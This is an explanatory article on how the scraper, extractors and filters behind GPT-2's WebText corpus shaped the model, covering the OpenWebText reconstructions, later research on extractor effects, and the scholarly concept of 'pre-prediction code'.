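# Web scrapers as pre-prediction code: how the gathering of GPT-2's training text shaped the model

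## GPT-2 and the text it was trained on

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to write new text one small piece at a time. The American company OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model was trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet.

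GPT-2's corpus, the body of text it was trained on, came from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI named it WebText. A program took links that Reddit users had posted, fetched the pages and kept their text. In 2023, the humanities scholars Minh Hua and Rita Raley proposed that such a program is part of the deep learning system, and they called this kind of code "pre-prediction code". Whether the way a corpus is made can change what a model does depends first on how a language model learns.

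### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 works with tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Byte pair encoding builds this vocabulary by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte (the unit in which computers store text) and repeatedly merging neighbours that often occur together. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare surname breaks into several. Since the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the model can handle any string. Without restrictions, the method wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the team blocked merges between letters and punctuation.

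Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these separate predictions:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, sₙ is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula is an identity of probability theory, so a program that predicts one token at a time can in principle represent any probability distribution over whole texts. In practice GPT-2 can use at most 1,024 tokens at once, and anything earlier has no effect on its prediction.

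Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/10 as the first token, "cat" 1/20 after "The", and "sat" 1/5 after "The cat". The three-token text "The cat sat" then has a probability of 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/5, or 1/1,000.

A text's probability falls as it gets longer, so researchers use perplexity, a measure that corrects for length. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is the nth root of the inverse of the text's probability, which makes it a per-token average. For "The cat sat" it is the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. A model that chose each token at random from ten equally likely candidates would also score 10. Lower perplexity is better, and a single very improbable token can raise it sharply. If the model had given "sat" a probability of only 1/5,000, the perplexity would have been 100 instead of 10.

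Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a corpus. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of the corpus, checks the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise those probabilities. It then repeats this with another stretch. This lowers the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Perplexity expresses the loss in a more readable form.

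Training uses only the text in the corpus. The model predicts each next token, and its prediction is compared with the token that actually follows. No person marks a sentence as true, useful or well written, so a false sentence affects the parameters in the same way as a true one. Common patterns have more influence than rare ones, because a pattern that appears a million times contributes a million terms to the average loss. The model has no direct way to learn about a subject that never appears in the text.

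GPT-2's early results fit this account. OpenAI found that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that were common in the corpus, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, and that it could do badly on highly technical or esoteric ones. This was a general impression, not a measured comparison, and esoteric subjects may also be harder in themselves. Radford and colleagues did measure a smaller effect. Some test datasets replace rare words with a fixed placeholder, a string that occurred just 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes. When the team removed as many such artefacts as it could from the test data, GPT-2's perplexity improved by 2.5 to 5 points, so part of the measured difficulty had come from formatting that was rare in the training text.

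A language model can still write text that its corpus doesn't contain. GPT-2 could write a news report about the discovery of talking unicorns, which presumably no newspaper had ever published. How much of the corpus a model absorbs also depends on its design, its size and how long it is trained. Radford and colleagues reported that all four versions of GPT-2 still underfit WebText, meaning that the corpus held more regularities than the models had learned.

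### Four models and a staged release

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network in which the prediction at each position in a text can draw on all the earlier positions, up to a fixed limit. OpenAI trained four versions on the same corpus. Radford and colleagues used the name GPT-2 only for the largest, but people later used it for all four.

| Parameters | Count first published | Layers | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Public release |
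|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 37.50 | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 26.37 | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 22.05 | August 2019 |
| about 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | 48 | 17.48 | November 2019 |

The two sets of parameter counts still cause confusion because the same model is called "117M" in older papers and "124M" in newer ones. The first counts were wrong, according to the notes in dominikbell's *gpt-2*, a public copy of OpenAI's archived code repository.

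WikiText-103 is a test made from Wikipedia articles, and the best earlier score on it was a perplexity of 18.3. The largest GPT-2 beat that without training on the test's own data, even though OpenAI had removed all Wikipedia pages from WebText. (These perplexities are per word and can't be compared directly with per-token perplexities, which would be lower.) The GPT-2 models in the table were all trained on the same corpus, so the table shows the effect of model size but not of changing the training text.

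OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. In February 2019 it released only the smallest model, some code for generating text with it, and the paper. It withheld the larger models because it feared that people would use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. In May it adopted a "staged release", in which each larger model would follow after a period of study. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the delay was meant to allow time for risk analysis at each size and give the public time to adapt. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the larger models offered less and less protection. OpenAI released the largest model on 5 November 2019 (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019) and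 said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By the end of the year, anyone could download the model code and the weights, which are the trained values of the parameters. OpenAI also published a list of the 1,000 web domains that appear most in WebText, the training text, but it never released the corpus itself, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a widely used download page for the model. OpenAI did not publish the scraper either. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the lack of both led Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen to build a public reconstruction, OpenWebText. For information about the original corpus, outsiders have to rely on two short paragraphs in the GPT-2 paper.

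The one exception is a sample of 250,000 WebText documents, about 3 per cent of the total, which OpenAI released in May 2019 to help researchers tell human text from machine text. The sample came from the test set, which OpenAI had held back from training, so it shows what kind of page the scraper gathered but not the pages GPT-2 learned from.

### Crawlers, scrapers and Reddit

Two kinds of program gather text from the web. A crawler discovers pages by starting from known addresses, downloading the pages there and following their links to others. A scraper fetches chosen pages and extracts the wanted content, leaving behind menus, advertisements and code. Many systems do both jobs, and writers often use the words interchangeably. Radford and colleagues call the archives of Common Crawl "web scrapes", although a crawler collected them.

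Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that maintains a public archive of the same name. According to Thompson's *What's in my AI* (2022), the archive goes back to 2008 and holds raw pages, information about them and extracted text. It was the obvious source for a large corpus in 2019, but OpenAI decided against it because too much of the text seemed poor, and used Reddit to choose pages instead.

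Reddit is a website where users post links and messages, comment on them and vote them up or down. It consists of many forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. A post's karma is its score, roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes. WebText included only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma.

"Scraper" is a better word than "crawler" for OpenAI's program because Reddit's users had already found the pages, and the software only had to work through their links. WebText's reach therefore depended on what those users thought worth posting and whether a few others agreed, whereas a crawler's reach depends on how web pages link to one another.

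### GPT-2 in 2026

GPT-2 is far less capable than current models, but researchers still use it often. Hugging Face counted about 10.1 million downloads of the smallest version in a single month in mid-2026. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, call that version a common reference point because it is cheap to train and well enough documented to check. To test new training software, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from random parameters on three consumer graphics cards. It reached a loss of 3.2588 on unseen text (a perplexity of about 26 per token), against a published figure of 3.29 (about 27). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes a task in which AI research agents try to train the same model in fewer steps than the baseline of 3,325.

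Readers of such work need to know which GPT-2 it concerns. Tran and Dang's model has the original architecture but was trained on FineWeb, which according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) is a filtered corpus of 18.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The agents' task also uses FineWeb, and neither uses WebText. Only the weights OpenAI released in 2019, and models built on them, carry the effects of the Reddit links.

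Leading models learn from much larger and more mixed collections. Few developers describe theirs in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo 3 family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other material. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts this at 23.7 terabytes, assuming four bytes per token, which is very roughly 600 times the size of WebText. Commercial models train on even more text. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion text tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, some users' conversations, printed texts and text generated by other AI models.

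The other large change is post-training, which shapes how a pretrained model responds. A model with only pretraining continues whatever text it receives, and may well answer a question with more questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes post-training as the stage meant to make the model an assistant with particular values. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The stages are no longer sharply separated, since the same team mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of what it counts as base training.

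OpenAI trained GPT-2 on raw text without human labels and then released it, so no later stage of training changed the behaviour it learned from WebText.

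## How the WebText scraper turned Reddit links into training text

OpenAI wanted GPT-2 to learn from text on many subjects and in many styles. Most earlier language models had learned from a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues hoped that a broader corpus would contain natural examples of many tasks. For instance, a page that quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English is an example of translation.

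The Common Crawl web archive was broad enough, but when Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le used it in 2018, they found many documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible". OpenAI had the same problem in its first experiments. Trinh and Le got their best results by using only the small part of the archive that most resembled their commonsense reasoning test. OpenAI rejected that solution because it meant choosing the model's tasks in advance. Having people sort through a whole web archive would have been "exceptionally expensive", but Reddit's users had already done some sorting.

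Radford and colleagues treated 3 karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This was a low bar, because a new Reddit post starts with 1 karma from the poster's own automatic vote, so a net gain of two votes was enough. Users were also voting on the post rather than the text of the linked page, and they could upvote a headline without opening the link.

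### From links to pages

The scraper started from outbound links, which lead from Reddit to other sites, so WebText contains the linked pages but not what people wrote about them on Reddit. OpenAI did not publish how it obtained the links, when it read the scores (which change as people vote), or how it treated a page that several posts linked to. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, later reconstructed WebText. Its guide to the reconstruction, *Dataset Replication*, implies that OpenAI counted each post separately for WebText. If so, a single post with 3 karma was enough to include a page.

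OpenAI also excluded links from certain subreddits. The GPT-2 paper's account of the corpus doesn't mention this step. The evidence for it is the model card, a short public description of GPT-2 in OpenAI's code repository. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020), a study of offensive text in language models and their training data, cites the card as the source for a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. OpenAI has not published the list. Because it blocked subreddits rather than individual pages, a page posted in a blocked subreddit could presumably still get in through a post in another one.

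The corpus has no links created after December 2017, but the text on the linked pages may be newer than the links. OpenAI hasn't said when it downloaded the pages, so the corpus may contain a page linked in 2012 as it stood several years later.

Radford and colleagues put the collection at 45 million links. The version that trained GPT-2 has slightly over 8 million documents, averaging about 5,000 bytes, or very roughly 800 English words. The document count is less than a fifth of the link count, but the share of links that failed may be smaller than that gap suggests. The team described GPT-2's corpus as a preliminary version of WebText, and the 45 million may include links from after its cut-off date. Dead pages, links to pictures and videos, repeated pages, foreign-language pages and Wikipedia articles could all account for part of the difference, but the team gave no counts for the steps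 in between, so the proportions are unknown.

A scraper fails to download some pages because they no longer exist, require a login or take too long to load. OpenAI published nothing about this step. By default, EleutherAI's scraper gave each page 30 seconds and skipped some addresses that obviously led to something other than text. It still took several weeks of computing time.

### How a text extractor finds the article

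A downloaded page is an HTML file, in which tags divide the content into nested boxes. One box may hold an article while others hold the menu, advertisements, links to related stories and readers' comments. Few pages label the article in a way a program can rely on, so a text extractor has to infer where it is. OpenAI used two extractors, Newspaper and Dragnet.

Newspaper is an open-source library for collecting news articles. It relies heavily on stopwords, common words such as "the", "of" and "is" that appear often in ordinary sentences but seldom in menus. The program counts the stopwords in each paragraph and ignores any paragraph that has almost none or that consists mostly of links. It adds each remaining paragraph's count to the score of the box directly around that paragraph, and half the count to the next box out. It can also add a bonus for early paragraphs. The program treats the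 box with the highest total as the article and discards most of what lies outside it. This suits news stories, whose paragraphs usually sit side by side in one box.

Dragnet, which Matthew Peters and Dan Lecocq introduced in 2013, cuts a page into blocks and applies a machine-learning classifier to each one. The classifier learned from pages on which people had marked the main content. It uses the amount of text in a block, the number of links, the ratio of text to tags, and the names that web designers gave to the boxes, such as "comment" or "footer". Because Dragnet classifies each block instead of picking a single box, it can keep text from several parts of a page. It also has a setting that keeps readers' comments along with the article.

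Radford and colleagues wrote only that they used "a combination" of Dragnet and Newspaper. They may have run Dragnet first and turned to Newspaper when it failed, or run both and kept the longer result. They did not publish the rule for combining the two extractors or the settings.

### What happens to a forum thread

The choice of extractor matters most on pages that don't look like news stories. Suppose someone on Reddit links to a thread on a gardening forum and the post reaches 5 karma. The thread opens with a six-paragraph question, with 20 stopwords in each paragraph. Ten people reply, each in one paragraph with 10 stopwords. The forum's HTML puts every post in its own box and all eleven boxes in a larger one.

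Without Newspaper's bonuses, the opening post's box scores 6 × 20, or 120, and each reply's box scores 10. The large box gets half of each post's score, 60 from the question and 50 from the replies, for a total of 110. The opening post's box scores highest, so Newspaper returns the question without any of the answers. Ten more replies of the same length would raise the large box's score to 160, and Newspaper would return the whole thread. But many forums put further boxes between the posts and the thread. The large box is then too far out to receive any points, so Newspaper returns a single post however long the discussion becomes.

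The same thing happened to at least one real page. In the part of WebText that OpenAI released, a discussion thread appears as a single post, and running Newspaper on the original page gives the same result. One case isn't enough to tell how common the problem was, and Dragnet may have preserved more of other threads. When a thread was reduced to one post, GPT-2 received only part of the conversation that Reddit's users had voted for, so it had less chance to learn how people answer each other.

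Whether this is an error depends on what counts as a page's main content, which Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call inherently ambiguous in *AICC*. For their own test, they included comments and discussion threads but not view counts or automatic recommendations. They had people mark the main content of 7,887 web pages, then measured how many five-word sequences each extractor's output shared with the marked text. Trafilatura, a popular rule-based extractor, scored 0.575 out of 1 on forums and question-and-answer pages, compared with 0.636 on all kinds of page. Their own extractor, which uses a small language model to label each block of a page, scored 0.767 on forums and question-and-answer pages. They didn't test Newspaper or Dragnet, but the result suggests that conversations were still difficult for rule-based extractors years after GPT-2.

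### Cleaning the extracted text

Radford and colleagues described most of the processing after extraction only as "de-duplication and some heuristic based cleaning". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as dropping very short documents, but they didn't specify which rules they used. They also didn't define a duplicate. Two copies of a news agency story with different headlines could count as one document or two, depending on the similarity threshold.

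EleutherAI's documentation for OpenWebText2, its reconstruction of WebText, lists the removal of non-English pages as part of this cleaning. OpenAI did not say how it detected a page's language. The filter evidently worked on whole pages, because French phrases remained in English ones. Radford and colleagues printed several of these phrases, including a Canadian candidate's deleted post and a remark about the French word for perfume.

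The team said it removed Wikipedia because many other datasets use its articles. If GPT-2 had trained on an article that later appeared in a test, a good score might have reflected memory rather than skill. Removing Wikipedia didn't prevent every overlap. The team later found that WebText contained *The Jungle Book*, which was also in the test portion of a reading benchmark built from children's books, so it reported its results on a different portion.

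### OpenWebText

When Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then at Brown University, rebuilt the corpus, they had to write their own rules for the unpublished steps. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*, they started with an existing dataset of Reddit posts, removed repeated links and links that didn't lead to web pages, and divided the downloads among several machines. They extracted the text with Newspaper alone, then used FastText, a text classifier from Facebook, to identify pages that weren't in English. Gehman and colleagues add that the rebuilt corpus, like WebText, used only links from posts with at least 3 karma.

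The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
links = URLs from Reddit posts with karma >= 3
links = links without repeats and non-HTML files

for each link:
    page = download(link)
    text = newspaper(page)
    if fasttext_language(text) == English:
        add text to documents

for each pair of similar documents (A, B):
    if similarity(5-grams of A, 5-grams of B) > 0.5:
        remove one of them

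remove documents with fewer than 128 tokens
```

The 5-grams are runs of five consecutive units of text. (The dataset card doesn't specify whether the units are words or characters, or whether one copy of each duplicate stayed in the corpus. The pseudocode assumes that one did.) The usual measure of similarity for such sets is the Jaccard index, the number of 5-grams the two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

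J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two documents have 300 different 5-grams each and share 210, they contain 390 different 5-grams between them. Their similarity is 210/390, or 0.54, so the rule removes one document. If they share only 180, the similarity is 180/420, or 0.43, and both stay. For documents of equal size, the threshold of 0.5 means sharing two-thirds of their 5-grams. The rule is fairly aggressive and can remove a page that reprints most of another and adds new material.

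Checking every pair would take too long, since 8 million documents form about 32 trillion pairs. Gokaslan and Cohen used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each document a short signature and compares only documents whose signatures partly match. In the common version called MinHash, a function turns every 5-gram into a number, and the signature records the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so that similarity can be estimated by repeating the procedure with different functions and counting how often the smallest numbers match. When the true similarity is 0.5, the typical error falls from about 0.16 with 10 functions to about 0.04 with 128.

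The 128-token minimum can exclude a long page if the extractor keeps only a small part of it. If Newspaper keeps only one 80-word reply from a long forum thread, that reply will usually have fewer than 128 tokens, so the last step removes it and none of the thread reaches the training text.

Gokaslan and Cohen ended up with 8,013,769 documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text. The original code was unavailable when EleutherAI wrote its documentation, but other programmers had published their own versions. The version by shevisj, in *OpenWebText*, uses one script to collect links from Reddit and another to download the pages. It also depends on Newspaper.

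### How close the copy is

OpenWebText is almost exactly the same size as WebText, but its content matches much less closely. Gehman and colleagues had a copy of WebText without the web addresses, so they matched documents by their text. They cut each document into five-character sequences, used MinHash with 128 functions to find likely matches, and then calculated the exact similarity with a threshold of 0.9. At least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29 per cent, also appeared in OpenWebText.

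The figure is a lower bound and probably understates how many web pages the two corpora share. Suppose both scrapers fetched the same article, but one extractor also kept comments that added a fifth more distinct sequences. The similarity would be 1/1.2, or 0.83, and the pair wouldn't count. Pages also change or disappear between downloads. OpenWebText's published steps include no blocklist of subreddits, and its rules for duplicates and short documents may differ from OpenAI's. Different time spans could also explain some of the mismatch, but accounts of them conflict. Gehman and colleagues describe the spans as different but overlapping, while EleutherAI gives December 2017 as the end of both.

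OpenWebText is therefore a good guide to what this kind of pipeline produces, but weak evidence of whether GPT-2 was trained on a particular page, because a page can be in one dataset and missing from the other.

### OpenWebText2

EleutherAI built OpenWebText2 to get more data and to publish the code for every stage. The group used Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and kept pages in all languages. It later included the dataset in the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*).

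| | WebText | OpenWebText | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Reddit posts | December 2017 | December 2017 | April 2020 |
| Karma needed | 3 on a post | 3 on a post | 3 in total over all posts |
| Blocked subreddits | yes, list unpublished | none described | none described |
| Text extractor | Dragnet and Newspaper, combination unpublished | Newspaper | Newspaper |
| Language | English, method unpublished | English, by FastText | all |
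| Near-duplicate rule | unpublished | 5-grams, similarity above 0.5 | 5-grams, MinHash with 10 functions |
| Minimum length | unpublished | 128 tokens | none described |
| Wikipedia | removed | no removal described | no removal described |
| Documents | slightly over 8 million | 8,013,769 | 17,103,059 |
| Text | 40 GB | about 40 GB | 65.86 GB |

The two karma rules can give opposite results. If three people post the same link and each post stays at 1 karma, the total is 3, so the page qualifies under OpenWebText2's rule but not WebText's. If one post reaches 4 and another falls to −2, the total is 2, so the page qualifies under WebText's rule but not OpenWebText2's. EleutherAI also released the raw downloads with the scores and subreddits, so other researchers can apply a different threshold without downloading the pages again.

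### How the extractor affects the trained model

Researchers have recently tested whether changing the extractor, which changes the corpus, also changes the model trained on it. Their experiments use Common Crawl and newer extractors, so they can't show how Dragnet and Newspaper affected GPT-2, but they indicate what kind of effect to expect.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on the same web pages and put each output through the same filtering and deduplication. jusText divides a page into blocks and classifies them by length, links and stopwords, which favours full sentences. Trafilatura is designed to keep a wider range of content, including lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simpler rules and is built for speed. Only 39 per cent of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor. Because the filter works on the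 extracted text, the same page can pass with one extractor and fail with another.

Although the two corpora contained largely different pages, the models trained on them did about equally well on standard language tests. Models of about a billion parameters averaged 28.3 with text extracted by Resiliparse and 28.6 with text extracted by Trafilatura over three training runs, a difference well within the normal variation between runs.

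*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports similarly small differences among the three extractors, with average scores between 0.440 and 0.447. A model trained on Common Crawl's own plain text, which still contains much of the menus and other clutter, scored 0.406, so removing clutter mattered more than the choice of extractor. The two studies had different results for which extractor keeps the most text. Resiliparse yielded the most in Li and colleagues' pipeline, with 193 billion tokens against 124 billion for jusText in one comparison. In the Blu-WERP study it kept the least, with 19 per cent of the material left after filtering, against 50 per cent for jusText. The filters differed, so an extractor's yield seems to depend heavily on the filtering that follows.

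Ma and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect on general ability. They ran Trafilatura and their own extractor on the same two Common Crawl archives, filtered both outputs in the same way, and trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of the largest GPT-2. Average accuracy over 13 tests was 50.82 per cent with their extractor and 49.74 per cent with Trafilatura, a gain of 1.08 points. The gain could come from differences in which text the extractors kept or in how they formatted it. *Dripper* (2025) gives the same figure for what appears to be the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

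Averages over general tests can hide much larger effects on particular skills. Li and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters on text that was one-fifth web pages with data tables. On a test of questions about Wikipedia tables, the model scored 11.9 per cent with Resiliparse, 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which usually deletes tables altogether. A model trained without the extra pages scored 1.1, despite training on twice as much text. These were single runs, but the gap between Resiliparse and the others is large.

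Resiliparse's win is surprising because Ma and colleagues had found it much worse than Trafilatura at preserving the structure of tables, scoring 0.02 out of 1 to Trafilatura's 0.34. Resiliparse puts spaces between the cells. Trafilatura tries to rebuild the table in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but sometimes loses the cells' contents. A model may learn more from a badly formatted table than from a tidy one with missing contents, although Li and colleagues couldn't rule out that other differences between the outputs explained the result. Either way, how faithfully an extractor reproduces the original page doesn't reliably predict how useful its output will be for training.

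Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pages that contain computer code. JusText often drops the code and keeps the prose around it, while Trafilatura tends to lose line breaks and indentation. The team added these pages to the last stage of a partly trained model's pretraining, then tested the model on programming problems in five languages. It solved 22.5 per cent without the pages, 25.0 per cent when Resiliparse had extracted them, 24.0 with Trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText. When the team trained models from scratch, the pages didn't help with any of the three extractors, and jusText again gave the lowest score.

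## What "pre-prediction code" means

The programs that made WebText finished running before GPT-2 generated any text, and nobody needs them to run the model today, so it isn't obvious that they belong to the same system as the model. The argument that they do comes from critical code studies, a field of the humanities in which scholars read source code as a cultural text.

### Reading code as a cultural text

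The field's founders launched it with a manifesto in 2006, on a panel Rita Raley had organised at a literature conference. Marino and Douglass (2023), in their *Introduction* to a special issue of *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, define it as the interpretation of the "extra-functional significance" of source code. By this they mean significance that grows out of how the code works, so a critic has to understand what a program does before asking what it means. In the same issue, Annette Vee studies FTBALL, a program written in BASIC in 1965. BASIC's promoters wanted programming to be for everyone, but FTBALL came from an elite college that admitted only men.

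This approach suits programs whose behaviour follows from their written instructions, but GPT-2's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which no programmer wrote. Minh Hua and Raley had doubted that critical code studies could do much with such a model. In *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023), they took up the special issue's challenge to try, and set out to map which parts of GPT-2's code do what. They hoped the map would make language models less mysterious and help ordinary users take part in shaping them.

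### Core and ancillary code

The source folder in OpenAI's public repository contained five Python files. Hua and Raley divided them into core deep learning code, which defines the model, and ancillary deep learning code, which "ordinary developers can replace". They offered the division as a heuristic and left open how to classify two of the files.

| File | What it does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| model.py | defines the network and computes its predictions | core |
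| sample.py | uses the predictions to choose a sequence of tokens | open question |
| encoder.py | turns text into token numbers and back again | open question |
| interactive_conditional_samples.py | asks the user for a prompt and prints continuations | ancillary |
| generate_unconditional_samples.py | prints text without a prompt | ancillary |

The interactive script is easy to follow. It waits for the user to type something, complains if the prompt is empty, converts the prompt to numbers, sends them to the model, converts the result back to text and prints it. Most of model.py consists of operations on large arrays of numbers. One line computes an activation function, which the network applies to numbers as they pass through it:

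GELU(x) ≈ 0.5x × (1 + tanh(√(2/π) × (x + 0.044715x³)))

The function turns 2 into about 1.95 and −2 into about −0.05, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Hua and Raley found such code easier to study as mathematics than as text. They thought ancillary code offered critics more to study, because it is closer to human language and developers can use it to turn the same predictions into very different products.

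Removing the two sample-generating scripts doesn't affect GPT-2's predictions, and most programmers who copied the repository replaced them with their own interface. The text adventure game *AI Dungeon*, for example, uses a file called play.py instead. Its supporting code rewrites GPT-2's output in the second person, filters out swear words and strings past events together into a story.

### Before and after a prediction

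Hua and Raley call this kind of ancillary code post-prediction, meaning it runs after the model makes a prediction. They suggest that the scraper behind WebText might also be ancillary code, but of a "pre-prediction" kind, and that it has "its own politics and significance". They concede that web scrapers have many other uses, but argue that one used to compile training data operates in the context of deep learning and therefore counts as deep learning code.

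The article discusses this idea only briefly. Apart from a later discussion of a scraper for the website Urban Dictionary, it is almost entirely about post-prediction code. It doesn't examine how WebText was made, define pre-prediction code in detail or test whether the WebText scraper fits the division between pre- and post-prediction code.

GPT-2 produces a text through many predictions, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so code that runs after one prediction also runs before another. For example, *AI Dungeon* has a "remember" command that feeds a player's notes into the model at every step. The command is therefore hard to classify as either pre-prediction or post-prediction. The term "pre-prediction code" is clearer if it covers only code that acts before a model makes any prediction at all. Training itself consists of predictions, so pre-prediction code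 has to finish its work on a piece of text before the model trains on it, as the WebText scraper did.

Whether code counts as "pre-prediction code" depends on the model in question. Ma and colleagues' extractor, for example, relies on a small language model, so it has its own core code and training corpus. It is also pre-prediction code for any model trained on its output.

### Is the scraper replaceable?

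Three steps connect the scraper to GPT-2's predictions:

D = S(W)

θ = T(D)

p = M(c, θ)

Here W is the web, S is the scraper and the other code that makes the corpus, and D is the corpus. T is the training program, and θ (theta) is the set of weights it produces. M is the computation in model.py, which takes c, the text so far, and gives p, the probabilities of the next token.

If OpenAI deleted S today, p would not change, because the weights already exist as a file. By this test the scraper is even more dispensable than the sample-generating scripts, since a user needs some script to see the output. But if OpenAI replaced S with a different scraper and retrained the model, D would change, and so would θ and p. Replacing the sample-generating scripts would not change p even if OpenAI retrained the model, because those scripts have no part in training.

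But a change in p is a weak test of cultural influence, because retraining GPT-2 from different random starting values would also change its probabilities, at least slightly. A better test is whether a new scraper causes a consistent difference larger than the usual variation between training runs. The extractor experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what researchers measure. Changing the extractor made no clear difference to average scores but a large difference to scores on questions about tables.

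The scraper doesn't fit Hua and Raley's definition of core code either. Core code produces predictions through deep learning operations such as matrix multiplication, whereas a scraper downloads and edits web pages. Calling the scraper core because it affects the weights would ignore the difference between gathering text and computing a prediction.

The word "replace" is part of the trouble, because developers can replace model.py too. Programmers have rewritten GPT-2 for other libraries, and their versions load OpenAI's weights and give practically the same predictions. Some replacement or repair is now necessary, because changes to TensorFlow, the library OpenAI used, have broken much of the original code. The useful question is whether the replacement can do something different without changing the predictions. It can for the sample-generating scripts, but not for model.py, or for the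 scraper if developers retrain the model.

Hua and Raley run into the same difficulty when they write that fine-tuning, their term for training GPT-2 further on a chosen body of text, "alters" the core code. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not model.py, so the statement is true only if the core includes the weights. If it does, the scraper helped to make the core, and calling the scraper "ancillary" is misleading.

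The division needs a third class, for code that helps determine the weights but doesn't have to run when someone uses the model. It would include pre-prediction code, such as the scraper, and the training program. Hua and Raley may have overlooked the gap because they based their map on the public repository, which had no code of this kind. In February 2019 OpenAI said it was withholding the dataset and the training code. An outside programmer known as nshepperd later wrote a training script, train.py, according to the notes to a later copy of the repository.

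### Hard cases

GPT-2's vocabulary, the list that encoder.py uses to convert text to numbers, matters both before and after training. In this list, " took" (with a leading space) is number 1718 and " having" is 1719. Swapping the two numbers after training would turn the prompt "She took" into "She having" for the model, and the predictions would go wrong. Swapping them before training would have made no consistent difference, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and the model would have learned the swapped ones. Which strings become tokens is less arbitrary, since it determines how encoder.py divides every text the model receives.

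The program that built the vocabulary is therefore pre-prediction code, while the vocabulary itself is part of the trained model, like the weights. The code in encoder.py that applies the vocabulary belongs with the core, because any replacement has to divide and number the text in exactly the same way. Hua and Raley also left open where sample.py belongs. It is ancillary, because a developer can change how it picks tokens without changing the probabilities it picks from.

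A deduplication script has the same kind of influence as a scraper, though it doesn't fetch anything from the web. If 40 newspapers print the same agency story, that story counts 40 times in the training loss unless a script removes 39 of the copies. The script may be a general tool that other people use to tidy search results, but on Hua and Raley's argument, it becomes deep learning code when someone uses it to prepare a corpus.

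Reddit's voting code is the hardest case. It computes the score that OpenAI's scraper read, including the automatic vote from each post's author. Without that vote, a link would have needed a net gain of three votes instead of two to enter WebText, and GPT-2 would have learned from a different set of pages. The voting code therefore passes the test, because changing it and retraining would produce a different model. But so would changing much other software, including the programs newspapers use to publish articles and the browsers people used to write their posts, and a category that includes all of these is too broad to be useful.

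Following Hua and Raley's emphasis on purpose, we can limit "pre-prediction code" to code that someone runs to prepare training text. OpenAI's scraper qualifies because OpenAI ran it to make a corpus. Reddit ran its voting code to rank posts, so that code is part of the source. This choice of definition doesn't make the voting code any less influential.

### The Urban Dictionary scraper

*This Word Does Not Exist*, a website that Thomas Dimson launched in 2020, uses a version of GPT-2 to invent words, with definitions and example sentences. Its public code includes urban_dictionary_scraper.py, which collects entries from Urban Dictionary, a site where users define words, often slang, and vote on one another's definitions.

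Urban Dictionary labels the parts of an entry in its HTML, so the scraper doesn't have to guess which part of a page matters, whereas the WebText extractors had to. For instance, it looks for an element labelled "meaning" and copies the definition from it. For each entry it stores the word, its web address, the meaning, outbound links, tags, the author, the time of creation, examples, upvotes and downvotes.

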